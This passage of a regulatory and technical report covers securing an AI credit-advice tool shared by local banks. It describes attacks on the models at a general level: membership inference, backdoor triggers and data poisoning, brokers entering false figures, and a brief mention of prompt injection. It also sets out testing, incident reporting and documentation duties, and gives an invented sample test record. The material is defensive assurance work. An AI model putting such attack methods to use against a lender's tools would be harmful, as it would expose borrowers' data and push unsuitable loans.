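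A local bank can carry out membership inference from outside if it plans ahead. For example, a bank with 5,000 past loans could randomly withhold 500 before sending the rest to the central institution, then later check whether the model treats the two groups differently. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the attack would wrongly flag only about five of the withheld loans, so the result would be rough. The bank also needs exact probabilities, which the developer can provide through a separate test interface that consumers cannot reach.

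Query tests are poor evidence that a model has no weaknesses, so the developer, or an auditor with access to the model, has to run the white-box tests. The local banks should get the results, including the failed tests, for the version they use.

The local bank can secure most of this only in the contract. For critical or important functions, DORA requires contracts to give the bank and its supervisor the right to audit the supplier. BaFin wants these rights to extend to subcontractors that support such functions, so that the bank can see AI logs, training environments and security measures during an audit. For a credit advice tool, the contract should also cover:

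- notice before any change to the model, the language model or the outputs, with time to test
- permission to attack the tool in tests, since a ban on reverse engineering could prohibit a copying test
- prompt warning when an attack succeeds at any other customer
- formats for exporting models and data, so that the bank can change supplier
- deletion of the bank's data and models when the contract ends

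A single local bank has little bargaining power against a large language model company. The central institution has more, and the AI Act will help it once the high-risk rules apply. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The supplier of an AI cloud service can also commission an audit against BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, which covers security and robustness from development to operation. The audit report is useful evidence about the service but cannot cover what the bank built on top of it.

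The central institution can also detect attacks that no local bank can. A broker who tries five salaries at one bank looks suspicious, but if the broker tries a different salary at each of five banks, each bank sees a normal application. The central institution should watch for this pattern across banks and be able to switch off the model for all 500 banks at once.

### What happens after an attack succeeds

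If an analyst finds signs of a backdoor in a new version of the model, the manager on duty should be able to suspend recommendations immediately, without calling a committee. Staff should then save the model, training data and logs before repairing anything, because a repair can destroy evidence of who planted the backdoor.

BaFin recommends keeping earlier versions of a model so that a bank can return to one after faulty training. In a poisoning case, the bank first has to find out when the false records entered the training data, since last month's version may contain the same backdoor. It also has to contact consumers who received a wrong recommendation, since any who have not yet signed the loan can still avoid the damage.

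Up to three laws may require a report.

| Law | What must reach the authority | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | A major technology incident, from the bank to its financial supervisor | 4 hours after the bank classifies it as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovery |
| GDPR | A breach of personal data, from the controller to the data protection authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after discovery |
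| AI Act, from December 2027 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system, from the provider to the market surveillance authority | In general, 15 days after discovery |

Altered loan records would probably count as an incident under DORA, though not necessarily a major one. If an outsider extracts borrowers' data from the model, the GDPR's reporting duty is the most likely to apply.

A broker who gets dozens of unsuitable recommendations by entering false salaries may trigger none of the three. The broker has not broken into a system or exposed anyone's data. Under the AI Act, a serious incident requires harm such as injury, serious damage to property or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights. An unaffordable loan alone does not clearly qualify. The bank therefore needs its own rule for recording and investigating manipulated advice.

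After a bank withdraws a tool, a random forest left on a former developer's laptop can still reveal its training records years later. BaFin advises banks to delete old models irretrievably and deactivate outdated versions. However, the bank may need to reconstruct what the tool recommended if, for example, a consumer who took out a 36-month loan on its advice complains in the third year. At withdrawal, the owner should therefore remove all working copies and keep one sealed copy with restricted access until the retention period ends. The data protection officer can check that someone then deletes it.

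### Model risk rules outside the EU

On 17 April 2026, American bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) supersedes a letter that had shaped bank practice since 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), an announcement by the national bank supervisor, the OCC, also withdraws 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

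The new guidance would cover only the scoring model in the example tool. It excludes generative and agentic AI, such as the chatbot, as well as simple arithmetic and fixed rules, such as the affordability calculation. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* confirms that the guidance still applies to other kinds of AI. Nothing in the guidance would prompt a bank to check whether the chatbot passes the right figures to the scoring model.

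The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, supervisors can still act when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks another law. The OCC's announcement covers validation, monitoring and suppliers' products but does not mention adversarial or privacy attacks. The agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

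The model risk guideline from OSFI, Canada's federal financial regulator, takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions. OSFI rejected requests to narrow its definition of a model. Banks must separately assess the models they buy, and must review a model's risk rating after events such as a drop in performance or a material change in its use, data or infrastructure. The guideline lists potential security impacts among the factors for that rating, and it includes privacy risks among the points to consider before building an AI model.

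Singapore's central bank issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. According to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the requirements for oversight and risk management systems start in October 2027. The requirements for controls over the AI life cycle, which would most naturally include attack testing, start a year later.

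In 2023, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published principles on model risk that include independent validation. They apply to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements using their own models, so a smaller lender could use the same credit tool without having to follow them.

### Is separate AI testing a duplicated duty?

Banks complain that they have to document the same system several times. The example tool needs an entry in DORA's register of suppliers, a DPIA, a model validation and, from December 2027, a file under the AI Act. A bank could have to file three incident reports about one poisoned dataset. In November 2025, the European Parliament called for rules on AI in finance that avoid unnecessary burdens, and the EBA took the same position in its factsheet. According to the National Law Review, the European Commission is expected to issue guidance to help avoid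 duplicate reporting.

The complaint about duplicated work is justified for both paperwork and testing. Banks can use one inventory, one supplier contract and one incident process to comply with several laws, and they gain nothing from describing the same model in four formats. If each of the 500 local banks spent 20 working days testing the same central model, they would spend 10,000 days in total and mostly find the same faults.

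The complaint is weak as an objection to the attack tests themselves, because the older checks are designed to find other faults. A penetration test can show that nobody can break into the server, but the tester has no reason to try a salary of 2,675 euros. A model validation measures accuracy on past loans, which a well-made backdoor leaves almost unchanged. A DPIA may identify membership inference as a risk without anyone measuring it. The example tool could pass all three and still recommend a loan for anyone who enters the right combination of purpose and term.

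Banks can avoid most of the duplication by adding these attacks to the tests they already run. The central institution would run the white-box tests once for each version, an independent auditor would check them, and every local bank would receive the results. Each local bank would test only what differs at its branch or website, such as its product list, its document checks and the figures it displays. A bank that had changed none of these could finish in a day or two.

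## The records that show the tool is reliable

If the central institution tests the model once for all 500 local banks, everyone else has to rely on its records. The consumer can't check the advice either. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ call a loan a credence good, which means that a borrower learns whether it deserved her trust only by using it, after she has signed a contract that may run for years.

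### What each record must prove, and to whom

| Record | What it must show | Main reader | Does a standalone tool outside the high-risk category need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents on the EDPB's list | Nobody is reasonably likely to recover a past borrower's data from the model | Data protection authority | Only if the bank claims that the model is anonymous |
| DPIA | The processing is necessary, and the bank has reduced the risks to people | The bank's managers, and the authority if high risks remain | Usually |
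| Technical documentation | The system meets every high-risk requirement | Market surveillance authority | No |
| Logs | What the system did, and when | Provider, deployer and investigators | Not under the AI Act |
| Instructions for use | How far the deployer can rely on the results | Deployer | No |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | How this deployer's use could affect people's rights | Market surveillance authority | No |
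| Copy of the recommendation | What the tool advised | Consumer | Yes |

The AI Act's records become compulsory for credit systems in December 2027.

For a claim of anonymity, the EDPB would ideally like an authority to find six things in the controller's file:

- the DPIA, or the decision that none was necessary
- the data protection officer's advice
- the design measures that make identification less likely, with the threat model behind them and the measures for each data source
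- the measures at every other stage of the model's life
- evidence of resistance to attack, including a theoretical analysis, the ratio of training data to parameters, and test reports that state who tested the model, when, how, how thoroughly and with what results
- what the developer told deployers and the people concerned, including about remaining risks

An attack test can't provide all of this evidence, so the authority should also ask whether the developers left out unsuitable data sources and, if they rejected pseudonymised data, why. The EDPB adds that measures applied to a model's outputs may give no protection against someone who has the model itself. Even if the bank rounds the percentages shown on screen, it still has to document what an intruder could extract from the model file.

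If a local bank uses someone else's model and personal data remain in it, the EDPB expects the bank to check that the developer did not process those data unlawfully. The bank also needs a record of this check, which covers where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The check should be more detailed where the bank's own use is riskier.

Under the GDPR, a data protection impact assessment describes the processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks to people and sets out measures against them. For the example tool, the bank would have to explain why it reads months of account transactions when a payslip might be enough. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the bank must consult the data protection authority before it starts the processing.

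The provider must prepare the technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date. It starts with the system's purpose and version, including how that version relates to earlier ones, according to *Technical documentation referred to in Article 11(1)* (2024). Annex IV of the Act also requires test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Providers of credit systems assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to read the file before launch. The first outsider to read it may be someone investigating a problem who can't ask developers who have since left. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which could help a local bank that has become a provider by putting its own name on the tool.

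The July 2026 text of the Act in *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification but not for credit. A credit tool's log only has to help people notice risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. For the example consumer, a useful log would contain her income of 2,400 euros and her repayments of 840, the source of each figure, the model version, the estimate of 13.4 percent, the 10 percent limit, the text on her screen and any earlier answers she changed. The Act's minimum retention period of six months is too short for a three-year loan.

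The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, and the circumstances that could change them. A local bank would learn very little from "97 percent accurate" alone. A more useful entry could read: "In 1,000 tests with profiles of people who should not borrow, false answers led the tool to recommend a loan 14 times. The bank had verified income and debts. We did not test incomes above 10,000 euros." A local bank that checks income only at the loan application would then know that the figure of 14 does not apply to it.

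*Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires any bank that deploys a high-risk credit scoring system to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The bank must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system could harm and how, who oversees it, and how people can complain. It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority on a template that the EU's AI Office has to develop, according to the text reproduced by the data protection consultancy DATUREX.

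The AI Act's record-keeping requirements don't apply to a standalone advice tool outside the high-risk category, but the bank normally still needs a DPIA, an entry in its GDPR register of processing, the test records that DORA requires, and the consumer's copy of the recommendation. The bank should also keep a log voluntarily. The consumer's copy shows that the tool recommended a 36-month term, but without a log nobody can later establish whether the tool read the consumer's debts correctly.

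### Using the same evidence more than once

The bank can store each piece of evidence once and refer to it by version in every record that needs it.

| Evidence | EDPB list | DPIA | Technical documentation | Instructions for use | Rights assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Summary | Partly |
| Origin of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Summary | No |
| Membership inference test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Summary | Partly |
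| Test with false answers | No | Partly | Yes | Summary | Partly |
| Accuracy for different groups | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Referral to a human adviser | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The instructions and the rights assessment still need separate conclusions. If the tool overestimates the credit risk of single mothers, the instructions must include a warning to deployers about the error, and the rights assessment must address possible discrimination.

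The law lets a bank partly merge the two assessments, so that the rights assessment complements a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that already covers part of it. *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form, begins with one description of the project that serves both. In the security part, the bank estimates the impact and probability of each risk, lists its controls, and then estimates both again. A measured attack rate supports the second estimate much better than the word "low". In the rights part, the bank also states how much effort a person would need to overcome the harm, which for an unaffordable loan could be years of repayments.

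In *How to track AI use and meet GDPR obligations effectively*, Kadlecová recommends linking records of AI use to the processing documentation that a company already has, and grouping similar uses into scenarios. GDPR duties depend on the purpose and risk of each use, so a bank can't cover all its uses with one entry per tool. A bank that uses one language model both to advise consumers and to summarise internal emails needs to assess the two uses separately.

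### What the Irish regulator found

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) has published a review of its AI supervision from 2021 to 2025. In those years it dealt with about 180 AI products and services and assessed thousands of pages of briefings, risk assessments, safeguards and compliance documents. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that by May 2026 AI made up 25 percent of the Commission's contact with companies, and generative AI made up 79 percent of that AI contact.

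Most of these cases ended with recommendations to the company. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process that lets the regulator influence a product before it processes anyone's data. Documents such as risk assessments are most useful at that stage, because the design is harder to change after launch.

Companies most often fail in what they tell people. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that 72 percent of the supervision team's decisions involved transparency. The regulator objected to notices that were hard to find, did not address users, or covered features people don't use. It also told companies that explaining the processing afterwards can't replace the explanation they owe beforehand. A bank would repeat these mistakes if it described its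 scoring model only in a general privacy policy, or explained it only after a refusal. It should instead show the explanation on screen before the tool's first question.

These figures come from companies that engaged with the regulator. The ones it names are technology firms such as Apple, Google and OpenAI, so the figures don't show how often banks fail in the same way. The regulator reports significant improvements in legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. It doesn't list resistance to attacks, so banks have to look elsewhere for a model of a good test report.

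### A complete test record

Suppose the central institution replaces the example tool's simple formula with boosted trees and tests whether the new model reveals whose loans were in its training data. All names, dates and results in this record are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Someone who checks a long list of people through the tool learns little about who is in the training data |
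| Model version | Scoring model 4.2, boosted trees, with the fingerprint of the file. Training data: 40,000 loans |
| Threat model | An outsider knows each person's full application and outcome, sees exact percentages, can make unlimited queries and has similar loan data, but lacks the model's file. One in 100 people on the list is in the training data |
| Attack | RMIA with 16 comparison models |
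| Why it counts as current | It was the strongest attack on boosted trees in the tests by Zarifzadeh and colleagues. The bank's research review of October 2026 found no better one |
| Data | 10,000 random training loans and 10,000 loans that the bank withheld at random before training. No borrower is in both groups |
| Pass mark | At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true positive rate must lie entirely below 1 percent. The owner set this on 5 October 2026 |
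| Reason for the pass mark | At 1 percent, only about one in eleven people whom the attack names would be in the training data |
| Result | The attack identified 37 of the 10,000 training loans, or 0.37 percent (interval 0.26 to 0.51 percent). Pass |
| Remaining risk | The tester retrained the model ten times on the same loans. The attack identified six borrowers every time |
| Tester and date | A. Weber, independent reviewer, 9 to 13 November 2026 |
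| Accepted by | M. Krüger, chair of the model risk committee. For the six borrowers, only until 31 March 2027 |
| Expiry | 13 November 2027, or earlier if the bank retrains the model, changes what the tool displays or learns of a stronger attack |

The pass mark applies to the upper end of the interval because a sample can make the model look better than it is. If the attack had identified 85 loans, the estimate of 0.85 percent would be below the limit, but the upper end would be 1.05 percent and the model would fail.

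The false positive rate is uncertain too, since it is based on just 10 of the withheld loans. The real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.18 percent. At the measured rates, about one in 28 of the people named would be in the training data. Even if both rates were at the end of their range that favours the attacker, it would be fewer than one in ten.

The model passed its test, but the bank should not use this record to claim that the model is anonymous. That claim has to hold for every borrower in the training data, and the attack identified the same six borrowers every time, which is strong evidence against it. The developers could require more borrowers at each end point of the trees, retrain the model and repeat the test before the end of March.

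The tester also has to record every run, because someone who tries the attack with five settings and reports only the weakest result can make almost any model pass.

### From test records to an argument

No single test shows that the tool's recommendations are reliable. Engineers who build railways or nuclear plants face a similar problem and often write an assurance case. They state one main claim, break it into smaller claims that together imply it, and attach evidence to each.

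"The tool is reliable" is too vague for a main claim. A testable version would be that at least 95 percent of the loans recommended by the current version suit the consumers concerned, until the next retraining. Five smaller claims would have to hold:

| Claim | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification describes good advice | Independent advisers' judgements on 200 cases | The advisers share the bank's habits |
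| The live tool follows the specification | Code review, file fingerprints and complete test applications | Someone updates a component after the test |
| The tool works with true figures | Checks on income and debts, and tests with false answers | A local bank postpones the checks |
| Nobody has corrupted the model | Comparison of loan outcomes with payments, and a search for triggers | A trigger uses more inputs than the search covered |
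| The risk estimates fit the current economy | Comparison of defaults with estimates | Defaults appear too late |

The table doesn't include the membership inference record. That record supports a separate argument about confidentiality, since a model could keep every borrower's data secret and still recommend the wrong loan.

Writing the argument down also shows how quickly doubts add up. If good test reports make the bank 95 percent sure of each of the five claims, and the claims are independent, it can be only about 77 percent sure that all five are true.

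The first claim is the weakest because whether a loan suits someone is a matter of judgement, while the bank can check the other claims against a file, a payslip or a payment record. Suppose the tool recommends loans in 4 of the 100 cases where the panel advised against borrowing, and correctly recommends them in the other 100. Then 4 of its 104 recommendations are wrong, but the true error rate could still be almost 10 percent, which is too high for the main claim. At the same observed error rate, the panel would have to judge more than 1,000 recommended loans to show that the true rate is below 5 percent. Few banks will pay experienced advisers to do that, so an honest bank would either claim 90 percent or wait for evidence from real customers.

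The team that writes the argument also chooses its evidence, and it has an interest in launching the tool. The independent reviewer should therefore agree in advance on what evidence would disprove each claim, and then look for that evidence. For the third claim, the reviewer could visit ten local banks to see when they actually check income.

### Unknown attacks, missing pass marks and revealing reports

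A test covers only the attacks that the bank tried, which is a serious weakness in a record that has to last a year. The bank can partly overcome it with evidence that doesn't depend on any particular attack, such as the theoretical analysis on the EDPB's list. In the invented record, one attack identified 0.37 percent of the training loans, and a better attack might identify more. If the bank had trained the model with differential privacy at ε = 1 per person, no attack could identify more than about 0.27 percent at the same false positive rate, but the model would be less accurate. No comparable proof exists for prompt injection, so the bank has to limit the damage by keeping the decision outside the language model. Expiry dates reduce some of the remaining risk because someone has to look for new attacks when a record expires.

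The AI Act, the EDPB's opinion and the BSI's test catalogue set no numerical pass mark for resistance to attacks. A bank could exploit this by choosing a pass mark that its model already meets.

The Act restricts that freedom. Providers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. A provider that sets its limit after seeing the results breaks the first rule. The remaining risk is easier to judge if the bank converts its limit into a number of people, because a supervisor or a debt counsellor can argue about whether 30 people is too many, but would find it hard to argue about 2 percent. Suppose 100,000 people use the tool each year, 30,000 of them should not borrow, and 5 percent of those 30,000 look for a false answer that works. The limit of 20 successful false answers per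 1,000 profiles of people who should not borrow, or 2 percent, then allows about 30 unsuitable recommendations a year.

Regulators could standardise how suppliers measure the risk that people in a model's training data can be identified, for instance by the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, and let the limit depend on the harm. This would be more useful than a single official limit, which would make suppliers easier to compare but ignore differences in harm. Identifying 1 percent of the people in the training data does limited harm if the data covers ordinary borrowers, and much more if it covers only people who defaulted.

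Detailed reports can also help attackers. Brokers could use a list of the false answers that worked to deceive the tool. Woollacott reports that some companies gave the Irish regulator a similar reason for telling people little about AI that detects fraud, but the regulator still required them to inform people before processing their data.

That duty doesn't require a bank to publish its test reports. The consumer needs to know that a model estimates her default risk, which data it uses and what the result means for her. She doesn't need to know how much income she would have to falsely report to change the result. The bank can give the full report to auditors and authorities, and give local banks the results, the test conditions and any weakness they have to guard against. It can withhold the exact inputs that exploit a weakness until the developers have fixed it. The local banks then have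 to trust a summary, so the auditor should confirm that it matches the full report.

The bank should handle the membership inference report with particular care because its raw results are personal data. They show whose loans were used to train the model, which is what the attacker wants to know. The bank should replace names with codes, store the key elsewhere, and let only the people who are fixing the model see the six borrowers' records.
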